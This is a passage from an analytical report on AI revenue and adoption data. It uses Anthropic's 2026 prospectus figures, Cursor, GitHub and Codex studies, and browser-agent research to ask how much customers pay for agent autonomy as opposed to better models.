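Unlike a price list, revenue shows how much buyers spent in total. By 2026 companies were earning billions of dollars from coding agents, even though chat assistants had reached the public first and had many more users. Revenue from the two is hard to compare because AI companies tend to report it by how customers pay, not by whether the money bought a conversation or a long piece of unsupervised work.

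The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) pointed out that this version had blanks where investors expected third-quarter revenue. An amendment on November 2 filled them in. The registration took effect on November 18, the day Anthropic set its share price (Anthropic, 2026).

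### Metered use and subscriptions

Anthropic divides its revenue into consumption-based revenue, from customers who pay for the amount they use, and subscription revenue, from fixed-price plans. Usage is usually counted in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The table's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The third-quarter figures were calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from the totals for the first nine months of 2026 in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

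| Period | Consumption-based revenue | Subscription revenue | Subscriptions as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $13.2 billion | about $3.7 billion | about 22% |

These are amounts earned, not run rates. Total revenue rose 144% from the first to the second quarter of 2026 and 47% from the second to the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports this slowdown in growth.

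Metered revenue and subscription revenue each include a lot of both agent and chat use, so they can't be treated as separate totals for agents and chat. The subscription figure covers the personal Pro and Max plans and the business plans, Team and Enterprise. Pro and Max include Claude Code, and Team and Enterprise have included it since August 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Folds Claude Code Into Business Plans With Governance Tools* (2025). An engineer who runs Claude Code all day on a $200 plan therefore adds to subscription revenue.

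Metered revenue includes payment for plenty of work that isn't autonomous. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) explains that a business that builds Claude into its own app pays based on how much the app uses it. The app might be an agent, a chat window on a shop's website, or a program that sends each incoming email to Claude once for a one-word category.

Claude's Enterprise plan probably contributes to both subscription and metered revenue. Sacra reports that the self-service version starts at $20 a month for each seat, with use charged on top at the rates developers pay. If Anthropic's accounts split revenue the same way, an employee who only asks Claude questions and one who delegates work to Claude Code all month each produce $20 of subscription revenue, but the second produces much more metered revenue.

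The subscription share rose from 17% in 2025 to about 22% in the third quarter of 2026, more likely because people were subscribing to use Claude Code than because chat was gaining on agents. Business plans included Claude Code for only the last four months of 2025 but for all of 2026. Lower token prices also raised the subscription share slightly by reducing metered revenue. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and adding all of that back to metered revenue would lower the subscription share by less than one percentage point.

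### What Enterprise users spend

The prospectus also contains a more direct comparison, between people on the same plan in the same quarter. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much.

The summary at the top of the 华尔街见闻 article wrongly applies the multiple to everyone on an Enterprise plan who uses Claude Code, although the article itself limits it to the top 5%. *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also limits it to the top 5% but calls them customers, which could mean whole organisations. That reading is implausible given the price list. A self-service Enterprise account must have at least 20 seats, which together cost $400 a month before anyone uses Claude, so an average below $75 must be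 per person. The subtitle of Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) also refers to users.

If people without Claude Code spent an average of about $75 a month, the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about $1,500 a month each. That is 20 times as much, so the top 5% alone would bring the average for all Claude Code users up to the average for people without it (0.05 × 20 = 1), even if the other 95% spent nothing. Claude Code users therefore spent at least about as much per person as people who did not use it. How much more they spent depends on the other 95%, and can't be determined from the published figure. The values in the first column below are invented, and the rest are calculated from them, taking the $75 as exact.

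| Average monthly spending of the other 95% | Average for all Claude Code users | Multiple of $75 | Top 5%'s share of the group's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $94 | 1.3 | 80% |
| $75 | $146 | 2.0 | 51% |
| $300 | $360 | 4.8 | 21% |

All three rows are consistent with the multiple of 20, but they describe very different markets. In the first, most people with access to Claude Code barely use it, and a few enthusiasts account for nearly all the revenue. In the third, an ordinary Claude Code user brings Anthropic several times as much revenue as a colleague who doesn't code. The median spending of Claude Code users would be strong evidence of which row is closest to the truth, because a few very heavy users would barely raise it.

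The amount spent by the top 5% of the other group is also missing. Spending on metered services tends to be uneven, so comparing the heaviest users of one product with the average user of another will produce a large multiple even when the products are similar. If the heaviest 5% of Enterprise users without Claude Code averaged $300 a month, for example, the gap between heavy users in the two groups would be a factor of 5.

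It is also unclear who the top 5% are. They may be engineers who run several agents at once. Some may also run Claude Code in automated pipelines that test and release software for a whole team, so one "user" does work for many people. These heavy users are compared with all Enterprise users without Claude Code, who may not be purely chat users because some may have delegated office work to Claude Cowork.

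Still, $1,500 a month is a lot to spend on one person's use of software. OpenAI charges a third of that, $500 a month, for ChatGPT Pro 500, its most expensive plan for individuals. Where the spending is metered, it is also better evidence of willingness to pay than a subscription of the same size, because the employer pays for each additional task and could save money by stopping. So some employers are apparently willing to pay at least $1,500 a month per person for some of their staff to use agents heavily. Their spending does not establish how much they would have paid for a copilot on the same model.

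### Run rates and absolute size

Revenue figures for single products are scarcer and less reliable than company totals. In October 2025, Inc. Russia (2025) relayed a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that Claude Code's annualised revenue was almost $1 billion. Anthropic confirmed to Reuters that its total annualised revenue was approaching $7 billion. Claude Code would therefore have accounted for about a seventh of the total, eight months after its first release.

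PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a June analyst note, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. That figure is probably out of date. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in late May. If both figures were current, Claude Code's share would have fallen from 14% to 5% in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with Futurum Group's view that Claude Code and enterprise adoption were the main reasons for the company's growth. The $2.5 billion may date from the start of the year, when Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, or it may exclude part of what customers pay to use Claude Code.

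| Business | Annualised amount | As of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | over $100 million | January 2025 | Run rate |
| Cursor | over $500 million | June 2025 | Run rate |
| Claude Code | almost $1 billion | October 2025 | Run rate, one unnamed source |
| Claude Code | $2.5 billion | June 2026 or earlier | Recurring revenue, PitchBook |
| OpenAI, all products | $13 billion | August 2025 | Run rate |
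| ChatGPT consumer subscriptions | $6–12 billion | February 2026 | Estimate from number of subscribers |

The last row is an estimate. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Simon Willison cites OpenAI's February figures of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and 50 million paying consumers. He assumes those consumers pay $10 to $20 a month, which would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year. Some pay $100 or more and others are on the $8 plan, so the true figure could be outside this range.

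Coding agents grew much faster than chat assistants in percentage terms in 2025, but chat still brought in most of the new revenue. Cursor's run rate increased fivefold in about five months, but it had started from very little, and the increase came to around $400 million. OpenAI expected to grow from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $20 billion by the end of the year, a rise of about 54%, or at least $7 billion. Inc. Russia's report attributes that expected growth to ChatGPT.

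The gap had probably narrowed a great deal by the third quarter of 2026. Claude Code would have earned about $2.4 billion that quarter even if its share of Anthropic's revenue had stayed at one-seventh. Fifty million ChatGPT subscribers at $20 a month would pay $3 billion over three months. The comparison is rough because the one-seventh share is a year old and comes from a single source, and ChatGPT may have gained many subscribers since February.

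Willison argues that this is why both companies turned towards agents. ChatGPT was very popular, but only 5.6% of its weekly users paid for it, and they paid a modest amount. A chat company grows mainly by adding subscribers, while an agent company can also grow when existing customers give its agents more work.

OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot are harder to add to the table because of how their makers sell them. OpenAI includes some use of Codex in every ChatGPT plan, so a $20 subscription pays for both a chat assistant and a coding agent. Any revenue figure for Codex depends on how OpenAI divides the $20, and the ChatGPT row above already includes some Codex revenue. Codex and ChatGPT Work had only about 3% as many users as ChatGPT in September 2026, but those users could account for a much larger share of revenue if most had paid plans. TechRepublic says Microsoft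 has started to bundle Copilot into its enterprise licences, which makes Copilot revenue hard to separate too.

GitHub Copilot would be the most useful of the three to compare with Claude Code. Both are for programmers, so the comparison would hold the buyer's occupation roughly fixed, and GitHub Copilot began as a copilot that completed lines of code. It has since gained an agent, however, so its total revenue would have to be split by how people use it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is mainly for office staff. If they pay less than programmers do, it could be because they value autonomy less or because their employers spend less on software for them.

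### Money counted more than once

Adding up the revenue of agent companies overstates what buyers spent. Cursor pays companies such as Anthropic for the models behind its editor. If an employer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor passes $60 of it to Anthropic, the two companies report $160 of revenue in total, although the employer spent only $100. The overlap depends on how much Cursor keeps and which models it uses. Sacra notes that Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and money that customers spend on Composer does not reach Anthropic.

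The same payments also make it harder to separate metered use from subscriptions. A programmer with a $20 Cursor subscription pays a flat rate, but when she uses Claude through Cursor, Anthropic records Cursor's payment as consumption-based revenue. Some of Anthropic's metered revenue therefore comes from other companies' flat-rate plans and isn't evidence that the people using the agents were willing to pay by the token.

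Part of the revenue gap between AI companies can also come from how they account for marketplace sales. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to 华尔街见闻. The cloud companies take a fee on these sales. If a customer spends $100 and the fee is $15, the AI company can report $100 as revenue and $15 as a cost (gross reporting), or report only $85 as revenue (net reporting). The Futurum Group warned before the public filing that Anthropic reports gross and so looks larger beside companies that report net. Customers pay the same either way, and the gross figure is the better measure of demand.

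Run rates can mislead in a similar way. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, which corresponds to $20 billion a quarter. The company had earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, so it would need another $46.8 billion in the last three to earn $80 billion in 2026.

### Why programmers might spend more anyway

Even with perfect accounts, we could not attribute the difference in revenue between Claude Code and a chat subscription to autonomy, because the products also differ in who buys them and what work they are used for.

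The first difference is how much users earn. If an engineer costs her employer $180,000 a year, a tool that saves a tenth of her time is worth up to $18,000 a year, or $1,500 a month, which is about what the top 5% of Claude Code users spent. If the tool saved the same share of time for an employee who costs $60,000 a year, it would be worth at most $500 a month. Revenue per user would be three times higher for the engineer, even with a tool that was equally autonomous in both jobs.

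Code is also easy to test, so the success of coding agents fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction about work that people can check quickly. We should not expect the same spending in fields where checking is slow. A buyer there might want autonomy just as much but pay less for it, because she also has to pay for the checking.

Claude Cowork, which sells a similar kind of autonomy to people who do not write code, offers a partial check on whether only programmers want agents. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, Cowork's adoption after its release in January 2026 outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. This gives some support to the view that office workers want agents too. But Anthropic was much bigger by then and could offer Cowork to many more existing customers. It earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in the whole first half of 2025.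 Adoption also does not measure how much users paid, and Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, some of whom presumably used Cowork, averaged less than $75 a month.

Agents also use far more tokens per task, which raises revenue when customers pay by the token. According to Sacra, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a hypothetical question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost about 2 cents. A hypothetical agent that fixes a bug in 60 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step, would use 3 million tokens of input and 60,000 of output. That would cost $13.20, as much as more than 700 of those questions. Anthropic charges less for input that the model has recently read, so the agent's real bill would be lower.

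An agent's large bill is still evidence of demand, since somebody has agreed to pay it. Suppose a programmer pays $13.20 for an agent to fix a bug that she could have fixed herself in an afternoon by asking the same model 30 questions, for about 54 cents. If she knows both prices, she values the agent's autonomy on that task at $12.66 or more. Revenue totals include the $13.20 but don't show whether the alternative was 54 cents of chat, a day of work by hand, or leaving the bug alone.

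Token revenue can also move in the opposite direction from the amount of work done. Anthropic states in the prospectus that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers who switched would need to delegate about two-thirds more tasks for their bills to stay the same. A company's revenue could therefore stay flat while use of its agents grew quickly.

The hardest problem is that the models were improving throughout. Digiday reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% in the last quarter of 2025 to 132% in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company lists Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons. Autonomy alone can't explain why spending rose when it did, because Claude Code was already an agent and had been available since February 2025. Capability alone can't explain it either, because a better model would have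 improved the chat assistant too. The new model plausibly made delegation worthwhile on tasks where the agent had previously failed too often, as happens when the invented buyer in the first section moves from the weak model to the strong one. But Cowork also came out in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic was advertising more, so the timing isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

### What 900% retention measures

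Anthropic's main statistic on repeat purchases is net revenue retention, which was about 900% at the end of September 2026. A company calculates net revenue retention by dividing what its customers from a year earlier pay now by what they paid then. Customers who have left count as zero, and the calculation excludes new customers. At 900%, a group that spent $1 million a year earlier would now be spending $9 million.

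Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue also rose by about 1,200% over twelve months, to about 13 times its earlier level. If both figures covered the same customers and the same period, businesses that were already paying a year earlier would account for roughly 70% (nine-thirteenths) of the latest revenue. Most of the growth would then have come from customers who had tried Claude and wanted much more of it, which is strong evidence that many businesses were not disappointed.

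The 900% figure is weaker evidence about agents in particular. Anthropic leaves individual Pro and Max subscribers out of the calculation because, it says, fixed-price subscriptions don't show the expansion and contraction that the measure is meant to capture. This is reasonable, since someone on a $20 plan can't spend more without changing plans, but it removes the customers whose behaviour would be most useful for comparing agents with chat. If Pro subscribers who used Claude Code cancelled less often than those who only chatted, that would be evidence of the agent's value to people who pay for it themselves, but the figure excludes both groups.

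The exclusion may also raise the figure slightly. Much of Claude's spread has come from developers who used it on their own and then persuaded their employers to buy it, according to 华尔街见闻. When an engineer cancels her Pro plan because her employer has given her an Enterprise seat, the calculation leaves out the lost $20 but includes the employer's new spending if the employer was already a customer.

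Because the measure adds up dollars, it gives little idea of how many customers stayed. If ten customers each spent $100,000 last year, and nine of them leave while the tenth now spends $9 million, retention is 900%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's customers behaved like this, but its five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue, so a few of them could have had a big effect on the figure. It would be useful to know the share of customers who renewed as well.

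Existing customers can also spend more without delegating more work, for example by giving Claude to more staff or because their own apps become popular and send it more requests. Anthropic's own products may have contributed too. Financial Express reports that more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both the developer platform and at least one of Anthropic's applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Those applications include the ordinary chat assistant as well as Claude Code and Cowork.

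### The merger of Cowork and chat

Comparisons like these will become harder as Anthropic merges Cowork with its chat product, which it began doing for Pro and Max subscribers in September 2026. Before the merger, a user's choice of product roughly indicated whether they wanted an answer or wanted the work done for them.

The merger removes what little separation there was between agent and chat revenue from subscriptions. A Pro subscriber pays $20 whether she delegates ten tasks a day or none, and she no longer has to open a different product to delegate. If subscription revenue rises in 2027, analysts will not be able to tell from the total whether agents or chat attracted the new customers.

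The meaning of the Enterprise comparison will also change as the merged product reaches business plans. In the third quarter of 2026, users without Claude Code were an imperfect stand-in for people who mainly chat. As more of these users delegate office work from an ordinary conversation, their average spending will probably rise, which would narrow the gap between them and Claude Code users. A reader who took that gap as a measure of what agents add would then mistake wider use of agents for a fall in their value.

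OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Sacra describes both companies as combining their coding agents with broader products for work. Revenue split by product will therefore become less informative each year for the two companies with the most to report. They could instead split revenue by how customers use the model, for example by separating tokens used to answer a single message from tokens used to work through many steps without further instructions. Both companies need records of token use for billing, so the main obstacle would be agreeing on how to distinguish a long answer from a short task.

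## Comparisons that hold the model fixed and vary its autonomy

A company's accounts can't separate what customers pay for autonomy from what they pay for a better model, but a few products come close because they let customers choose how much the AI does on its own. A programmer using Cursor can have the editor complete a line of code or have an agent make the whole change. A Claude Code user can approve every action or turn approvals off, and a ChatGPT subscriber can ask a question or open Codex. The same customers can use the same or similar models either way, so differences in salary, occupation and model quality distort these comparisons much less than they distort comparisons of revenue.

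Most of this evidence is about what people use, not what they pay, because the more autonomous option seldom costs extra. A user's choice therefore shows at most whether she values the autonomy, not how much, as with subscription plans that include an agent at no extra charge. If she picks the supervised option, she may just not know about the agent.

We can sometimes put limits on the amount, though. Suppose a programmer who values her time at $90 an hour gives Claude Code a job that would require 60 approvals of ten seconds each. Switching the approvals off saves her ten minutes, or $15. If she does so, she must expect the extra mistakes to cost her less than that, so her autonomy premium for the job is between zero and $15. If approving would have kept her at her desk for all 45 minutes of the job, the upper limit is $67.50.

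### Cursor's agent and its autocomplete

In 2025 Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied what happened after Cursor made its agent the default mode. He compared organisations that already used Cursor before the agent came out with organisations that did not use Cursor during the period. He counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits and colleagues accept into the project. These rose 39% in the first group relative to the trend in the second. Schulz (2025), Cursor's president, summarises the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents*.

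The extra code doesn't seem to have been worse. Programmers reverted merged changes about as often as before, and bug fixes made up a slightly smaller share of the work. The average merged change stayed about the same size, so teams were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Sarkar also counted every organisation that could have used the agent, whether or not its staff adopted it, which reduces the risk that the result reflects only enthusiasts.

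The weak point of the 39% estimate is its comparison group. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the estimate rests on 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without. It also reports that weekly merges rose by "more than a quarter" among adopters. Both figures could be right if merges were falling in the comparison group. Those eight organisations did not have Cursor, so the study does not compare an agent with a copilot on the same model. If the models available in Cursor improved during the period, some of the 39% is due to that improvement.

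Experienced programmers accepted the agent's work more often, with an acceptance rate about 6% higher, relative to the average, for each standard deviation of extra experience. Junior programmers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete. Schulz had expected the opposite. He suggests that senior programmers may be more confident in judging the agent's code, which would fit the model of Huang and colleagues, in which the same AI is worth more to a worker who is better at finding its mistakes. He also suggests that senior programmers may give the agent better-defined tasks.

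Cursor's counts show a larger change over a longer period. Truell (2026) writes in *The third era of AI software development* that Cursor had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, and twice as many agent users as Tab users by February 2026. The number of agent users per Tab user therefore rose fivefold in eleven months. Both features come with the same subscription, so plan price cannot explain the switch. But Truell, one of Cursor's founders, attributes it mainly to better models, which could keep track of more material and carry out longer sequences of actions. Most users apparently preferred Tab's autocomplete when the models were weaker and the agent when they were stronger, much like the invented buyer whose autonomy premium was −$5 on one model and $55 on the other.

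*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete increased commits, the bundles of changes that developers save as they work, by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The move to unattended agents adds the most autonomy, but it raised commits by only about 17% (2.8 ÷ 2.4). These figures count commits rather than finished software, which matters more to an employer.

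Releases of finished software rose by just 30% with all three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so additional AI code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows.

An agent is worth much less if its value is measured by releases rather than merged code. If merged code were the final product, a 39% increase from an engineer who costs $180,000 a year would be worth about $70,000 a year. If releases rise by only a sixth as much, as they did relative to commits in the GitHub data, the gain is worth about $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month. This estimate crudely combines two studies, and it measures the value of moving to an agent from whatever the engineer used before. It is still a more plausible limit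 on what an employer would pay than a figure based on merged code.

The GitHub study doesn't hold the model fixed either, since the measured effects followed the timing of major model launches. Not all studies find a gain. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which agentic tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%.

### Switching off approvals in Claude Code

The approval setting in Claude Code offers a cleaner test because it changes who approves the agent's actions without changing the model or tools. As the first section described, users switch to full automatic approval more often as they gain experience, and the most experienced do so in over 40% of sessions. Manual approval is the default, so these users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. Anthropic cautions that part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to a preference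 they already had, but that would still be a preference for more autonomy.

People also often decline autonomy when it is free. In the same figures, experienced users worked without full automatic approval in just under 60% of sessions. They probably know about the setting, since they see the approval request so often. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Some employers may forbid automatic approval, and some code is too important to leave to an agent. Whatever the reason, a seller who charged for removing approvals would probably find no buyer in many of these sessions.

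Very long runs are also rare. The growth in run length described in the first section concerned only the longest one in a thousand turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, according to jc-aiwiki, a collection of third-party notes on AI research. Experienced users interrupted about one turn in eleven. Most of the autonomy in this product therefore saves the user a series of small decisions rather than hours of work.

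The longest runs of Anthropic's models lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic cites this as part of its evidence that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. But a sudden improvement in capability would also produce a smooth increase in autonomy if users took weeks to discover what a new model can do, and some took longer than others. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study by Sarkar and Cursor of developers at 500 companies. When better models arrived, developers at first did more work of the same difficulty, and they moved on to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, midway through the period when the longest runs nearly doubled.

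### Codex and ChatGPT

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison using OpenAI's records. It reports, for June 2026, how many active users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and how much of the models' output came through Codex. All of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as contractors.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
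|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and Enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than a model's capability, because use differs across settings where the same model is available. They conclude that context matters, including whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, and whether anyone is in place to review its work. This is good evidence that access to a capable model is not enough to make people delegate. It is weaker evidence of how much they want to delegate, since an office worker may want autonomy but have no use for Codex if it cannot open the company's files.

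Less than 1% of people on personal plans used Codex over the course of a month, although even the free plan included some use of it. For most of the others, Codex evidently offered too little beyond ChatGPT to justify the effort of learning about it and trying it. In June, Codex was still mainly a tool for software work.

Fewer than 1% of users used Codex, but they produced 16.5% of output tokens through it. If nearly everyone also uses ChatGPT, the average Codex user generates at least about 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average ChatGPT user does in ChatGPT. Token counts exaggerate the difference in value, however, because agents write a lot that nobody reads. The products also overlap, since 22% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool such as a file or a web page, compared with about 60% of Codex turns.

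Use was just as uneven within occupations. On business plans, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Cursor reports a similar pattern in 2026, with the top 10% of its users consuming nearly two-thirds of all tokens. Among the users Cursor classes as most engaged, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Running several agents at once is a reasonable sign of autonomy, because a person can't follow every step of each. An average autonomy premium would therefore describe few customers, since most would pay little or nothing and a small group might pay a great deal.

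OpenAI's own staff come closest to showing what people do when cost and access are not obstacles, because the company trains them and sets no limits on their use. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from about 20% in early April 2026 to about 75% within a month. The same people had ChatGPT as a supervised alternative throughout, but largely stopped using it for work. However, they paid nothing, their employer was encouraging them to switch, and the tools were improving at the same time. Their usage is therefore an upper limit on how far use would spread if people had to pay.

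### Browser agents and the problem of low use

The evidence on agents that operate a web browser is weaker. There appears to be no public study comparable to the one on Codex for Operator or the ChatGPT agent mode that replaced it. OpenAI moved the feature from its $200 plan to its $20 plan, but the company could have done so whether or not people used it. It is therefore hard to assess claims that consumers rejected or embraced these agents.

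There is better evidence that the early products often disappointed. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das asked 31 people to try typical tasks with Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match their expectations, and the agents were poor at the self-monitoring needed to work with a person. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to identify browsing agents, excluded Google's Project Mariner because the test version available then could not complete the tasks. If few people used browser agents in their first year, the agents' failures explain it at least as well as a dislike of delegation.

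A third explanation is that the tasks are too small. Suppose a user needs *i* minutes to instruct the agent and check its work, *h* minutes to do the task by hand, and *c* minutes to clean up after a failure before doing the task herself. Delegating saves her time only if the agent's probability of success *p* satisfies

*p > (i + c) ÷ (h + c)*

If a user spends two minutes instructing and checking an agent, and three more cleaning up after a failure, a task that takes ten minutes by hand is worth delegating when the agent succeeds more than 38% of the time (5 ÷ 13). The threshold is 83% (5 ÷ 6) for a three-minute task, such as ordering a regular grocery item, and only 8% for an hour-long one. An agent could therefore be good enough for many programming jobs and still waste its user's time on household errands. The calculation assumes that the user notices every failure. Undetected mistakes,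 such as a flight booked for the wrong day, would raise all three thresholds.

The largest study of a browser agent is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). It analysed hundreds of millions of queries from the first months of Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The study counted a query as agentic only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email account. Perplexity opened Comet to subscribers on its $200 plan and some people from a waiting list in July 2025, to $20 subscribers in August, and to everyone in October.

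The average user in the July group was twice as likely to use the agent as the average user in the October group, and made nine times as many agentic queries. But the July group had had access for 105 days when the data end on October 22, and the October group for only 20. Per day of access, the July group made less than twice as many queries. The gap could be smaller still, since many people in the October group probably started some days after the launch. The ninefold difference is therefore poor evidence that people who pay $200 a month value autonomy far more. In addition, Perplexity subscribers who paid $200 before Comet existed were paying for something else.

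The occupations of Comet's users are more informative. People in digital technology made up 26% of users and 28% of those who tried the agent, so they were hardly more likely than others to try it. People in marketing and sales made up 7% of users but 10.5% of agentic queries, and managers and entrepreneurs were also over-represented. People who don't write software are therefore also interested in delegating to an agent, at least when it is free. These ratios only compare groups with one another and don't measure what share of all Comet users tried the agent.

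To distinguish weak demand from failing agents, a company could compare users whose first few tasks succeeded with users whose first few failed. If both groups soon stopped using the agent, its reliability was not the main problem. In a related study since published by Perplexity, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) found sessions that began with nearly identical requests to two Perplexity products, Search and the more autonomous Computer. Computer worked without the user for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search, and its rate of dissatisfaction per query was 55% lower. Yang and colleagues estimate that a person would need 269 minutes to finish the matched tasks with Search alone, compared with 36 minutes using Computer.

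If the estimate is right, Computer saves $233 of a worker's time per task when she costs $60 an hour, and her employer should be willing to pay up to that amount to use Computer instead of Search. The estimate is probably too high, because people may have taken a request to Computer after Search had already failed at it, and an agent helps most with those tasks. Yang and Zyskowski also matched the tasks but not the models, so a better model may explain part of Computer's advantage. Their comparison does suggest that users are happy with autonomy when the agent finishes the work, which is evidence against the idea that people rarely used browser agents because they disliked delegating.

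### Different models at similar autonomy

If customers pay mainly for capability, they should move their spending between equally autonomous agents when one gets a better model. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 looks like a test of this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's revenue growth at about 45% over three months, close to the 47% that Anthropic's later figures imply and far below the 144% of the previous quarter. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical use. He writes that people disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both agents, so autonomy would not explain a shift from one to the other.

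The slowdown is smaller in dollars than in percentages. Quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and about $5.3 billion in the third. Without the price cuts that Anthropic says cost it $600 million, third-quarter growth would have been about five percentage points higher. Astra is unlikely to have caused much of the slowdown, because OpenAI only began releasing it in early September. Mowshowitz himself mentions other possible causes, including data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model and a seasonal dip in use.

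Jellyfish, which sells tools for managing software teams, has data on the use of coding agents by 276,000 customers, according to Inc. Russia. Products based on Anthropic's models accounted for almost a third of the code changes submitted for review, the largest share of any supplier. Jellyfish's head of AI products said that Astra had not slowed Anthropic's growth. His explanation was that large companies had built their working methods around Anthropic's tools and that switching suppliers is difficult and expensive, partly because agents handle instruction files differently.

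Both accounts can be true. Existing customers may stay with Claude Code while new customers or additional projects go to Codex, so Anthropic would grow more slowly without losing customers. Jellyfish also found that Codex appeared in its data only once Astra was available. Codex was already an agent before then, so if it was absent because it lacked customers, and not because of how Jellyfish collected the data, the better model made businesses adopt it.

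Inertia also limits what renewals show about buyers' preferences. A customer who stays shows that the current agent is worth its price, but not that she prefers it to the alternative. Jellyfish puts spending on coding agents at about 2% of total development costs, after a tenfold rise since the start of the year. A rival that did the same work for 20% less would therefore save a company 0.4% of its development costs, which may not be worth the trouble of switching.

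The evidence for capability is stronger within one product. In the study of 500 companies that Melas-Kyriazi describes, the average Cursor user sent 44% more messages a week in March 2026 than in July 2025, as new models came out. Simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. The study had no comparison group without the new models, and autonomy was not quite constant, because Cursor launched agents that run on their own computers in the cloud near the end of the period. Users may also have sent more messages because they had more mistakes to correct. Still, the faster growth in complex requests suggests that people will hand over more work to better models, and that better models therefore raise the value of autonomy itself.

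Capability would be fairly easy to price in this setting. On Cursor's benchmark, as of November 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 50.0% at an average cost of $2.85 per task, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at $6.54. A customer who pays by use and picks Neon over Opus for such a task pays, on average, $3.69 more for a more capable model at the same level of autonomy. Cursor could publish how often customers make that choice, but there is no equivalent pair of prices for autonomy.

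None of the comparisons that hold autonomy fixed and vary the model measures how much customers would pay to avoid going back to a supervised product. A programmer who switches from Claude Code to Codex because its model is better is choosing between two agents, and she may value the autonomy of either at hundreds of dollars a month.

### The cell without a price

Each of the four cells in the invented example pairs a weak or strong model with a supervised product or an agent. The table places each comparison in those cells. "Weak" and "strong" are relative, and the browser agents of 2025 count as weak because they often failed at their tasks.

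| Comparison | From | To | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, approvals on and off | Strong, supervised | Strong, agent | Choice of a free setting |
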